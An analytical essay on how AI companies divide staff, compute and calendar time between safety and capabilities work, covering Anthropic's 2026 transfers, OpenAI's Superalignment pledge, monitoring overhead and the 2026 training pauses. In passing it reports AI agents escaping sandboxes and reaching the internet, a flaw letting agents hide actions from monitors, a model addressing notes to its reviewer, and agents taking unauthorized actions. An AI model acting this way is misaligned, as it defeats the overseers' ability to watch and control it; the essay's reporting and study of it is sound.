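Engineers who write reinforcement-learning tasks know how a model might cheat on them, so they are good at finding flaws in the scoring. Inference engineers, who make a finished model answer quickly and cheaply, know how to run a monitor on every answer without keeping customers waiting. Pre-training researchers choose the data a model learns from and can leave out instructions for growing a pathogen.

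Recruiters for safety teams look for much the same people as other AI recruiters do. The recruitment post *come work on dangerous capability mitigations at Anthropic* called for a strong background in applied machine learning or machine learning research, but didn't require specific safety experience. The skills don't overlap completely, though. Someone who excels at keeping 10,000 chips busy may have no useful ideas about how to tell whether a model is deceiving its testers.

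Experience with the very largest models is even rarer. Only a few companies train them, and they keep most of the details secret, so nobody can learn the work at a university. A safety team that needs someone who knows how these training runs go wrong has to borrow from the team planning the next run or hire from a rival, which can be very expensive. In June 2025 Sam Altman said that Meta had offered some of OpenAI's staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he had some reason to exaggerate because Meta is a competitor.

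Credit also tends to go to people who release things. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who spent about a year at OpenAI, described the company in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025), soon after he left. He had worked on Codex, a programming agent that a team of about 17 people built and launched in seven weeks. Shortly before the launch, the team asked ChatGPT's managers for experienced engineers, and two joined the next day. He wrote that people became leaders at OpenAI mainly by having good ideas and carrying them out.

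French-Owen also wrote that more people worked on safety than outside critics assumed. Most dealt with practical risks such as abuse, self-harm and help with making biological weapons, and fewer with the risk that AI systems might seek power. OpenAI didn't publish most of this work, which he thought was a mistake.

He was one engineer on a launch team, and he didn't claim that the company neglected safety staff in promotions. But an engineer who worked on Codex can show it to a future employer, while someone who spent the same seven weeks on an unpublished safeguard has little to show. This is the multitask problem applied to a career, and publishing more safety work would reduce it.

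The two borrowed engineers also show how easily staff can move when managers agree. A security team could have borrowed them just as quickly if it had had an equally persuasive reason. A launch date is very persuasive, and safety work often doesn't have one.

### How many people work on safety

The clearest public figures on the number of safety staff at one company come from OpenAI in 2024, and they differ by a factor of five. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that departures had reduced the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can) from about 30 to about 16. In November, Lilian Weng, who had led OpenAI's safety systems team and was leaving the company, said the team had more than 80 members.

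Both counts could be right, because Kokotajlo was counting people concerned with the dangers of future, much more capable AI, while Weng's team included engineers, project managers and policy experts who made current products safer. French-Owen recalled that OpenAI had a little over 1,000 employees when he joined in May 2024 and more than 3,000 a year later. If the total in late 2024 was between those figures, Kokotajlo's 16 were between 0.5 and 1.6 per cent of the company, and Weng's 80 were between 2.7 and 8 per cent.

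Shah, Farquhar and Dragan wrote in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (2024) that the team studying the most severe risks at Google's main AI laboratory had grown by 39 per cent in 2023 and, by the time of publication, by another 37 per cent in 2024. That is fast, but the rates don't show how large the team is. McAleese estimated in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* that about 600 people worldwide did technical AI safety work full-time. He counted staff at organisations and teams that work explicitly on AI safety, so he would have missed an engineer on a product team who spends one day a week on safeguards.

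An invented company with 1,000 technical staff shows how much the definition can change the answer.

| Who counts as safety staff | People added | Running total | Share of technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment researchers | 40 | 40 | 4% |
| Also red-teamers and staff who prevent misuse | 60 | 100 | 10% |
| Also security engineers | 100 | 200 | 20% |
| Also a quarter of the time of 200 product engineers | 50 | 250 | 25% |

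The share rises from 4 to 25 per cent without anybody changing jobs. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had always devoted a "substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, which could mean almost any figure in the last column.

The wide definition, which counts security engineers, has some justification because a stolen model can do harm. But any company of that size would employ security engineers to protect its payroll and customer data, even one that sold accounting software. The narrow definition also includes work that improves the product. Anthropic says that its alignment researchers develop the methods, environments and data for training Claude to be helpful as well as honest and harmless. They also work on the assistant's personality, which customers notice and pay for.

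A headcount can also change a great deal during a year, as Anthropic's did in 2026.

### Anthropic's transfers

Anthropic transferred about 150 product engineers as part of a security effort it began in April. It disclosed the number on 31 August, along with its response to the summer's security incidents. *Anthropic resumes external cyber tests after Claude AI hacks* (Dey, Reuters), published that day, didn't mention April, so readers could easily have taken the transfer for part of that response. Many of the engineers had probably returned to their usual jobs by July, when the incidents came to light.

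The security team had asked for the effort because it thought the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences. Mythos was capable enough for well-resourced attackers to want to steal it, and Anthropic's own staff were using many more autonomous agents. The work took priority over other projects, including research, where necessary. According to Anthropic, researchers also rotated out of pre-training and reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security, and product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before its members could return, and most teams had met them by early summer.

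If all 150 engineers stayed for three months, they contributed 37.5 person-years of work. A headcount in May would have included all 150, but one in August might have included hardly any.

The second round of transfers took more people from the teams that make models more capable. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and described voluntary steps that Anthropic had taken. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that dozens of technical employees had already moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, most of them from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams. More than 100 others were following them, including some of the company's senior technical leaders.

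Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and prevent theft of its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes Amodei as saying the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

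The transfers are good evidence that managers at one leading company think its capabilities staff can do safety work. They also show that a company can move people much faster than it can hire them. More than 100 people is several times the number Kokotajlo counted at OpenAI in 2024, although he used a much narrower definition.

They don't show how useful the transferred staff were. A researcher who has spent years on reinforcement learning may need months to become good at alignment research, and will take up some of an experienced colleague's time while learning. The spring transfers probably required less training, because many product engineers already know how to restrict access to a server.

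Anthropic may also have given up unusually little by lending staff to safety projects in the second round, because a pre-training run was on hold and the people who were going to run it had less urgent work. It will give up more if they are still on those projects when the run begins. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented all these steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

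Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks the delay will make very little difference. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he reports that his group's model gives a median postponement of dangerous capabilities of two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues while the run is delayed. His estimate doesn't include the transfers. If more than 100 capable researchers stop improving models for a year, that could slow the research, so the transfers may affect the pace of development more than the delay does.

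All of this is Anthropic's own account. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical blog Tech Trenches, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or can check when pre-training starts. Anthropic released new versions of two models ten days before it listed its shares on the stock market, and the essay appeared eleven days after the listing. So the delay didn't hold up the products the company was selling that autumn.

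The blog also found some support for the delay. In the prospectus it filed on 26 October, Anthropic told investors that it had recently decided to postpone pre-training a new model by more than a month. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal action, so even this critic believes that something changed. The prospectus doesn't support the claim about staff transfers, however. To check that claim, Anthropic could let the outside evaluators now working inside the company compare staff lists from October and March, which would be far easier than judging whether a model is aligned.

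### Separate teams and embedded staff

A company can put its safety staff in a team with its own manager and budget, or place them inside the teams that train models and build products.

Embedded staff usually have more influence over everyday decisions. A safety researcher who sits with the reinforcement-learning team can question a badly scored task before any model is trained on it, whereas a separate team may hear of the task only when the model behaves strangely. The Durham miners did better when the men who might cause a problem also had to fix it. Many of the goals in Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap likewise require people in different departments to work together.

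Embedded safety staff have less independence. The manager who decides their pay and promotion may also have promised a release by June. Even if nobody tells them to ignore a problem, they may feel pressure to do so, because colleagues who raise fewer problems seem easier to work with.

Embedded testers are also poorly protected from reassignment. If one spends three weeks fixing bugs for a launch, the organisation chart doesn't change, and perhaps only the tester knows that three weeks of testing were lost. A separate team has a manager who will notice and complain. That manager can also defend an unwelcome result, although other teams may find it easier to ignore a result that comes from outside.

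Senior executives can still close a separate team all at once. OpenAI has closed or merged several such teams since 2024, including its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people.

| Date | Team at OpenAI | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Superalignment | OpenAI dissolved it and moved its work into other research teams |
| October 2024 | AGI Readiness, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI | Its leader left and its members went to other teams |
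| September 2025 | Model Behavior, about 14 researchers who shaped how models respond to people | It joined the larger team that trains models after pre-training |
| February 2026 | Mission Alignment, six or seven people who promoted the company's mission | OpenAI disbanded it, gave its members other jobs and made its leader "chief futurist" |

Miles Brundage described the end of the AGI Readiness team in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), and TechCrunch reported the 2025 and 2026 changes. The teams did different work, and under a narrow definition only Superalignment was clearly a safety team. OpenAI kept many of the teams' members, so the amount of safety work may not have fallen immediately when a team closed. But the company lost managers whose main job was to argue for that work, and former members may have different priorities after a few months on another team.

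The merger of OpenAI's Model Behavior team shows why executives embed people in development teams. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, told staff that he wanted to bring the team's work closer to model development. This is a sensible aim, because a model's tone and honesty depend heavily on how the company trains it. The merger may have given these researchers more influence or tied their work to another team's schedule, depending on who now sets their targets.

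These closures don't prove that separate teams are more likely to be cut than embedded safety staff, because cuts to embedded staff are harder to see. Journalists can report the end of a team with a name and a leader, but they are unlikely to hear that a product group has reduced its safety staff from six to two. Outsiders notice when a separate team closes, which is part of the value of having one.

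Google DeepMind, by contrast, brought several groups together in one AI safety and alignment organisation in early 2024. According to Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, the organisation includes the team that studies severe risks from future AI and another that does safety training for the current Gemini models. The second team has to work closely with the people who build Gemini, but both teams report to someone whose main responsibility is safety.

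Anthropic has also mixed the two arrangements. According to its Alignment Science blog, one of its research teams planned to work closely with the Safeguards organisation, which builds protections for released models, to find out quickly whether the team's methods worked in practice. During the freeze on training environments in April, the people who had built each environment tested and repaired it while specialist teams rebuilt the shared software. Every repaired environment then needed a new certificate before it could be used in another training run.

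Having builders make the repairs and someone else certify them seems better than either arrangement alone, because the builders know the environment best and the certifier doesn't lose a bonus if the environment fails. A company could similarly let safety staff work inside a training team while a separate safety manager decides their pay and has to approve any transfer. A chief executive could still move them, but nobody could move them just by asking for help with a launch.

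Outside evaluators have the best protection from reassignment because they work for another organisation, but they may see less than employees do. The blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI have not given their evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property.

### Whether safety-minded people should join

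People who worry about AI have argued for years over whether to work for the companies that build it. Their decisions affect how many safety researchers these companies can hire, and perhaps how the companies behave.

Amodei's case for joining starts from the claim that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI. If several companies will build powerful models anyway, somebody will decide how to train them and what to do when a test goes badly, and it matters whether that person is careful. Lawfare quotes Anthropic calling its existence a "calculated bet" that safety-focused developers should be at the frontier if powerful AI is coming regardless.

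Some safety work is very hard to do from outside an AI company. No academic could have spotted the notes to "the reviewer" that led Anthropic to discard three days of training, because the model was unreleased and the training records were private. Even METR's investigators had to leave out how training had produced the behaviour of OpenAI's agents.

Employees may also influence other companies. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they rejected. He writes that once a few people have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which companies compete to be responsible because it helps them attract staff and customers. This is plausible because researchers are scarce, and a company that offers huge bonuses to a few people will probably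 care why they turn it down.

This kind of influence depends more on which company people choose than on what they do after joining. A researcher who joins the least careful company hoping to reform it shows its managers that they can recruit good people without changing anything. The researcher would need to achieve a lot inside the company to make up for that.

Opponents can accept all of this and still say that the recruit may make little difference. If the company would otherwise have hired someone nearly as good, the recruit's effect is the difference between the two, adjusted for what each would have done elsewhere. With U for your contribution in the job, V for the runner-up's, A for what you would achieve elsewhere and B for what the runner-up would achieve elsewhere, the net gain from joining is

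(U + B) − (V + A)

Suppose U is 10, V is 8 and A is 5, and the runner-up would otherwise write ordinary software, so that B is 1. Joining then causes a net loss of 2. If the runner-up would instead do good safety work elsewhere, so that B is 4, joining produces a net gain of 1. If there is no suitable runner-up and the job would stay empty, the gain is 10 − 5 = 5. Joining can therefore do good or harm depending on whether there is a suitable runner-up and what they would otherwise do.

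A company with too few safety staff can move engineers over from capabilities work, as Anthropic has done. A volunteer from outside who fills the gap may therefore leave an engineer free to keep making models more capable. This is only a problem if the company would otherwise have made the transfer, and before 2026 few people would have expected one as large as Anthropic's.

Another objection is that companies change the people who join them. Employees own shares, have friends in the office and hear the company's reasons every day, while its critics are mostly strangers to them. As a result, employees may sincerely come to believe that each compromise was necessary. The pressure can start before they join. Zvi worries that candidates will praise a practice so that Anthropic sees them as a good cultural fit, which would give rival companies a false idea of what matters to recruits.

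The objection about credibility applies even to employees who never change their minds. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) describes a debate in which the commentator Liron Shapira accepted that Anthropic's staff were genuinely worried. He thought this made matters worse, because when a company full of worried experts builds AI anyway, it suggests that the problem is manageable and that it is acceptable for anyone to build AI. His opponent, the YouTuber Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but agreed that it would be better if nobody were progressing towards superintelligence.

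A researcher can join an AI company without endorsing it. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher known for his work on power-seeking AI, explained his move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). He wrote that the technology such companies were building had at least a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic was not immune to the pressures of a race. A frank statement like this limits how much the move misleads the public, but far more people will learn that he joined than will read his reasons.

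Amodei concedes part of the opponents' case. He writes that the Race to the Top works best for the leading company, and that the leader also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that it still works to some extent for companies that are behind. Zvi takes this as a reason not to compete for first place. A safety researcher who makes Anthropic's models more trustworthy may also help the company sell them and pay for the next, more capable one.

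People on both sides also point to Anthropic's record. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, listed conduct that he thinks fits badly with Anthropic's stated aims, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and ending its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Amodei replied with his own list, which included holding back Mythos, filtering biological questions very strictly, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Zvi agrees that these choices required sacrifices, but believes that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

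Neither list settles the argument about whether to join an AI company. A company with thousands of employees may act well because its founders wanted to, and would have done so without any particular recruit. It may also act badly, but less badly than it would have without that recruit.

Better evidence could be gathered, mostly from records the companies already hold. Recruitment records would show how long safety jobs stay open and how close the second-choice candidates came. A log of objections raised by safety staff, with what happened to each, would be better evidence of their influence than a list of the company's best decisions. Staffing records could show how many people hired for safety were still doing it two years later and how many had moved to capabilities work. To measure conformity, researchers would have to survey people before they accepted an offer and again two years later,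 and compare them with people who had turned down similar offers. The effect on credibility is the hardest to measure, though an experiment could test whether people trust the same safety policy more when they know the company employs prominent critics of AI.

Until someone collects this evidence, the case for joining depends heavily on the particular job. It is strongest when a safety post has been empty for months, the work needs access to unreleased models, and the company agrees not to move the recruit to other work. It is much weaker for a capabilities post that five other people could fill, even if the candidate hopes to influence colleagues informally.

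## How they compete for computing power and time

A researcher who moves from pre-training to alignment still needs computing power. She may have to train a dishonest model on purpose to find out whether a test can detect it, and then train several more to check that the first result wasn't a fluke.

People who complain that safety is expensive for an AI company may have any of three costs in mind:

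- research compute, which safety researchers need for their own experiments
- safeguard compute, which monitors and filters consume while they run alongside other work
- calendar time, which the company loses when training or a release has to wait

Safety and capabilities work compete for computing power, which a company can buy more of, and for time, which it cannot. A manager can cut the budget for safety research without stopping anything else, but safeguards need more compute as the work they protect grows, so twice as many agents need roughly twice as much monitoring. OpenAI has used the figure of 20 per cent for research compute in one announcement and for safeguard compute in another, and the two figures measure different things.

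### The Superalignment pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a new team under Ilya Sutskever, the company's co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The team had four years to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. It planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one and then run it on vast amounts of compute. OpenAI said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over those four years.

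OpenAI's promise was narrower than many people thought. It covered a share of the compute the company had obtained by July 2023, not compute it acquired later. The South China Morning Post described it as 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which is easy to read as a fifth of all the compute the company would have in that time. OpenAI also expected many teams to contribute, so it hadn't clearly promised the whole share to the Superalignment team.

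The schedule was vague too. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) quotes a source who said the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent in each of the four years, 5 per cent a year, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years and most of the total in the fourth. To see how much this matters, suppose OpenAI had 100 chips in the first year and doubled that number every year, reaching 800 in the fourth.

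| Reading of the pledge | Chips in each of years 1–3 | Chips in year 4 | Share of the fleet in year 1 | Share of the fleet in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 20% | 2.5% |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 5% | 0.6% |
| Mostly in the last year | 1 | 17 | 1% | 2.1% |

Even on the most generous reading, safety work's share of the chips would have fallen from a fifth to a fortieth without anyone breaking the promise. Over the four years, safety work would have received 80 of 1,500 chip-years, or about 5 per cent. On the other two readings, it would have received 20 chip-years, or 1.3 per cent.

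Kahn spoke to six people familiar with the team, and all said it never received anything close to 20 per cent of the July 2023 compute. OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra chips between reviews, but the sources said senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests. The team still did some research, including experiments in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

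daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, which summarises an investigation by the New Yorker, puts the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent. That doesn't quite prove that OpenAI broke its promise, because a share of 1 or 2 per cent in the first year fits the last row of the table. But if OpenAI had meant to catch up in 2026, it could have told the team so, and it would have had less reason to keep refusing requests in the meantime.

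The share was also roughly what ordinary budgeting might have produced. When the team closed, it had about 25 members in a company of a little over 1,000. The pledge promised these 25 people far more computing power than their numbers would normally justify, so any manager with a launch to prepare had a reason to object.

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever, then a member of OpenAI's board, voted to dismiss Sam Altman. Altman got his job back and Sutskever never returned to work, so the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its chips. Another source said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, in which case the boardroom fight wasn't the main cause. On either account, the team seems to have had to bargain inside the company for compute that OpenAI had publicly promised.

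OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in May 2024, and Leike resigned days later. Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities "for quite some time" (Fortune, 2024) and that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and gave its members other jobs. Altman and Brockman replied that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They favoured rigorous testing of models in development over theories about how to make future ones safe.

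Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, notes that OpenAI presented the closure as a way to bring the researchers into its wider research organisation, though he thinks critics have good reason to be sceptical. The move may have made chips easier to get, since an alignment experiment could now share the budget of the model it was studying. But it also made the pledge harder to check, because no single team's budget could show whether OpenAI was keeping it.

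### What companies disclose now

No leading AI company appears to publish the share of its compute that goes to safety research. In February 2026 OpenAI's Mark Chen said that long-term, foundational research took up most of the company's compute and investment, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026). "Foundational research" could include finding better ways to train larger models, so we can't tell from his statement how much went to safety. In August OpenAI said that it was devoting more compute to understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), but without a starting figure we can't tell whether the increase was large or trivial.

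A company could usefully disclose what percentage of its total chip-hours safety researchers used over a stated period, along with a list of what it counted as safety. Companies have a commercial reason to hide the total, because it would help rivals estimate how many chips they have, but the percentage alone wouldn't reveal the total. Outside evaluators could check the percentage against records of which team used which chips.

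### Proposals for a fixed share

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Unlike OpenAI's pledge, this amount would grow with the company, because it would be a share of current spending. The commitment would also apply to all of them, so no company would have to act before its competitors.

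A third of research spending covers much less than a third of a company's chips, because many chips are used to serve customers. If a company has 100 chips and uses 40 for customers, 60 are left for research, and a third of those is 20.

A company could easily meet the rule on paper, because the definition of safety compute is as flexible as the definition of safety staff. It could get most of the way to a third by counting its security tests, its filters for customers and any training that makes a model follow instructions better.

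A spending rule also rewards spending, whatever the results. A team that has to use 20 chips will use them all, even if it has good ideas for only ten. A company could give a third of its research budget to safety and still launch a model before its testers had finished. A smaller, strictly defined share, such as 10 per cent for experiments that nobody expects to improve a product, would probably be more useful than a loosely defined third, because outsiders could tell whether the company had complied.

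### What the monitoring overhead is a share of

OpenAI's more recent 20 per cent figure concerns safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, describes a monitoring system that OpenAI expanded after the attack on Hugging Face. Small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every step as it writes. They pass anything suspicious to larger automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's reasoning and everything it did with its tools.

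OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20 per cent of "the inference compute being monitored", and says the figure varies substantially from one kind of work to another. Inference means running a model to get output from it, as opposed to adjusting the model. Reinforcement learning involves a great deal of inference, because a model has to attempt each task before a computer can score the attempt. OpenAI requires the monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests, and whenever anyone runs Astra, a more capable model that it was then preparing for release, with tools. It doesn't list pre-training among the work that must be monitored.

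The system therefore adds about 20% to the computing power used for the work it covers, rather than taking up a fifth of OpenAI's computers. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, describes it this way and reports that OpenAI won't bill customers for it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* gives the correct base but then, less accurately, describes the overhead as "a fifth of an advanced computing cluster".

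Even if the monitors covered everything in a cluster, they would occupy a sixth of it. Work that used to need one chip now needs 1.2, so a fixed fleet of 100 chips can do only 100/1.2 = 83.3 chips' worth of the original work. The other 16.7 chips run the monitors. If the monitors cover only a fraction *m* of the work and add an overhead *h*, the fleet's output falls to

1 / (1 + h·m)

of its former level. The table applies this to a fleet of 100 chips and adds a 20 per cent budget for safety research for comparison.

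| Arrangement | Chips running monitors | Chips for safety research | Chips left for the original work |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring and no safety research | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 20% overhead on 30% of the work | 5.7 | 0 | 94.3 |
| 20% overhead on all the work | 16.7 | 0 | 83.3 |
| 20% of the fleet for safety research | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| 20% for research, and 20% overhead on the rest | 13.3 | 20 | 66.7 |

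The 30 per cent figure is hypothetical, since OpenAI doesn't disclose how much of its work the monitors cover. If they covered that share, the company would lose less than 6 per cent of its output, about a third of what a careless reading of the announcement suggests.

Full monitoring and a 20 per cent research budget leave similar amounts of computing power for other work. A successful experiment can make every later model safer, whereas a monitor protects only the job it is checking and has to run again for the next one.

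Compute for monitoring is harder to cut, though. The Superalignment team had to request chips every quarter and was often refused. Once a company makes monitoring a condition of training, the monitors automatically get compute whenever a training run does. A manager who wants to reassign that compute has to change a safety rule, and colleagues will probably notice.

### The pauses of 2026

A company that can't get extra chips for monitoring can still do it by letting a ten-week training run take twelve weeks. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both lost time more directly by stopping some of their work.

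| Company | What stopped | How long | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face attack |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August; start not disclosed | New safety and security requirements after the attack |
| OpenAI | Astra work outside the most secure environments | From 7 August, until each job met the new standard | Signs that Astra might be a "Critical" cybersecurity risk |
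| OpenAI | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, ending on 1 October | A research model's access to the internet |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests | Over by 31 August | The incidents it disclosed in July |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some | The same incidents |

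None of these stopped a whole company. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during OpenAI's summer pause. The main disruption began on 20 July, when OpenAI shut down the service in which models run code during training. It later restored a restricted version and then reviewed each job separately. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the compute going to reinforcement learning fell sharply. Until 6 August, most of the chips running reinforcement learning experiments on Astra were testing the new safety and security measures.

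The length of the hold on the largest run is uncertain. On 18 August OpenAI called it a planned run that remained on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company "restarted" it on 28 August. If the hold began on 20 July, it lasted a little under six weeks. Some smaller experimental runs were still waiting on 1 September.

OpenAI says its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but hasn't quantified either. Experts told Fortune that the compute OpenAI used to investigate the attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. This is a small part of the total cost, which also includes the engineers' time and any revenue lost because models were delayed.

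The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI ended its September pause on 1 October, when it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, and announced this on 23 October. During the pause, it barred internet access and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that some agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. The pause was short but evidently worthwhile, because the next training run would otherwise have started in an environment with the same flaws.

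METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed every flaw affecting the safeguards on its released products, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

Anthropic said it used its pauses in training to install real-time monitors and strengthen its sandboxes (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*). Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still needed human review or better monitoring tools.

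### Where the chips went

A pause in work on one model can reduce research overall by much less than its length suggests. In the week after OpenAI restricted Astra on 7 August, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the fall.

These percentages are enough to work out how OpenAI had divided the chips. If Astra had A chips and the other models had O, then

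0.172 × O = 0.85 × 0.592 × A

so O is about 2.9 times A. Out of every 100 chips doing this work, Astra had about 25 and the other models 75. A week later Astra had 10 and the others had 87, a total of roughly 98 after rounding. Astra lost more than half its chips, while the total fell by about 2 per cent.

This served OpenAI's purpose, which was to limit work on one possibly dangerous model, but it would disappoint anyone who hoped the restriction would slow AI research in general. OpenAI likewise suggests that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to the compute that new rules free up. One simple answer would be to decide in advance that safety researchers get first use of it. OpenAI did something similar when it chose to move safety and alignment work into its new secure environments before other work.

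### Whether companies mind delay more than lost compute

Some people who follow AI companies argue that managers will readily give safety teams a few per cent of the compute but will resist anything that delays a release. This is plausible. If a safety team takes 5 per cent of the chips, a 100-day training run takes about 105 days (100/0.95), and in a fast-growing company hardly anyone may notice. But a safety review that delays a launch by six weeks affects everyone who has promised something for that date. On this view, a safety team should ask for chips and people, do good research and try not to delay releases.

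Critics reply that a company could then gain a reputation for safety by giving safety research a few per cent of its compute, and still release what it would have released anyway. This is a real danger if managers ignore the researchers' findings. But a well-equipped team might discover a training method that makes the next model safer without delaying it, and such a method could be worth more than a short delay.

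The Superalignment case only partly supports the claim that compute is easy to get. The team received a small share, but managers refused its requests for more, even though a public promise supported those requests. Other researchers may have had the same difficulty. One person familiar with OpenAI's research plans told The Irish Times that original research of any kind was difficult there, and that getting resources became "increasingly political" for anyone outside the central teams. Chen rejected this description. If it is accurate, the shortage affects any work that won't soon help the next model, as we would expect from the multitask problem.

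The events of 2026 seem to weaken the claim that companies resist delay. OpenAI interrupted the training of its best models twice and reportedly shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra, and Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model. But most of the stoppages were short. OpenAI said on 7 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and by 1 September it considered the model's safeguards good enough for release.

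OpenAI's two general pauses lasted 25 days in total, or about 7 per cent of a year. A 20 per cent overhead for monitoring takes a sixth of the output of the work it covers, equivalent to losing 61 days of that work every year. The overhead applies to only part of the company's work, and more chips can make up for it. Even so, OpenAI committed a large amount of compute permanently, partly so that it could start training again. The claim fits this case better if it is revised to say that companies will give up a lot of compute for safety when doing so shortens a delay.

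Outsiders mostly learn of the delays that companies choose to announce. If a head of testing asks for another month and the chief executive refuses, the public may never hear about it. The Superalignment team's refused requests became known only because people talked to a reporter, though several feared losing their jobs or shares. Records of every safety request for compute or time, with the answer to each, would be a much better test of how safety work fares against capabilities work than the announced delays alone.

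### Incidents or earlier policy

If companies delay their work only after something has gone wrong, we can infer little from the events of 2026 about how they will behave in a year without such incidents. OpenAI stressed in August that its new measures were not simply a reaction to the Hugging Face attack but part of a broader tightening as models became more capable. Altman told the journalist Alex Heath, whom Zvi quotes, that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and that it was a good time to slow down.

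The restrictions on Astra are the best evidence for OpenAI's account. Astra took no part in the attack. OpenAI restricted it because test results suggested it might reach the highest risk level in the Preparedness Framework, a policy the company first published in 2023. A rule written long before the attack therefore caused a delay. But Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff had said earlier that week that the company was already slowing its tests while it improved security. The attack may have made managers apply the rule more strictly than they would have in June.

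Earlier policy explains much less about the other stoppages. OpenAI halted the use of internet-connected tools immediately after it discovered the attack, and the September pause followed another escape. When it announced its August measures, the company said it needed an approach that went beyond the existing framework, which suggests that the framework alone would not have required all of those measures.

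Anthropic's position changed even more visibly. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic believed its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might call for a pause like OpenAI's. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused tests and training environments after the July incidents. Its later delay to pre-training, which Amodei said no incident had prompted, is a better example of planned caution, though by then the company had learned over the summer where its defences were weak.

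Roon, a commentator widely believed to be an OpenAI researcher, welcomed the pauses but asked the companies to act "proactively" next time, before they lose control of anything. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who called for "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

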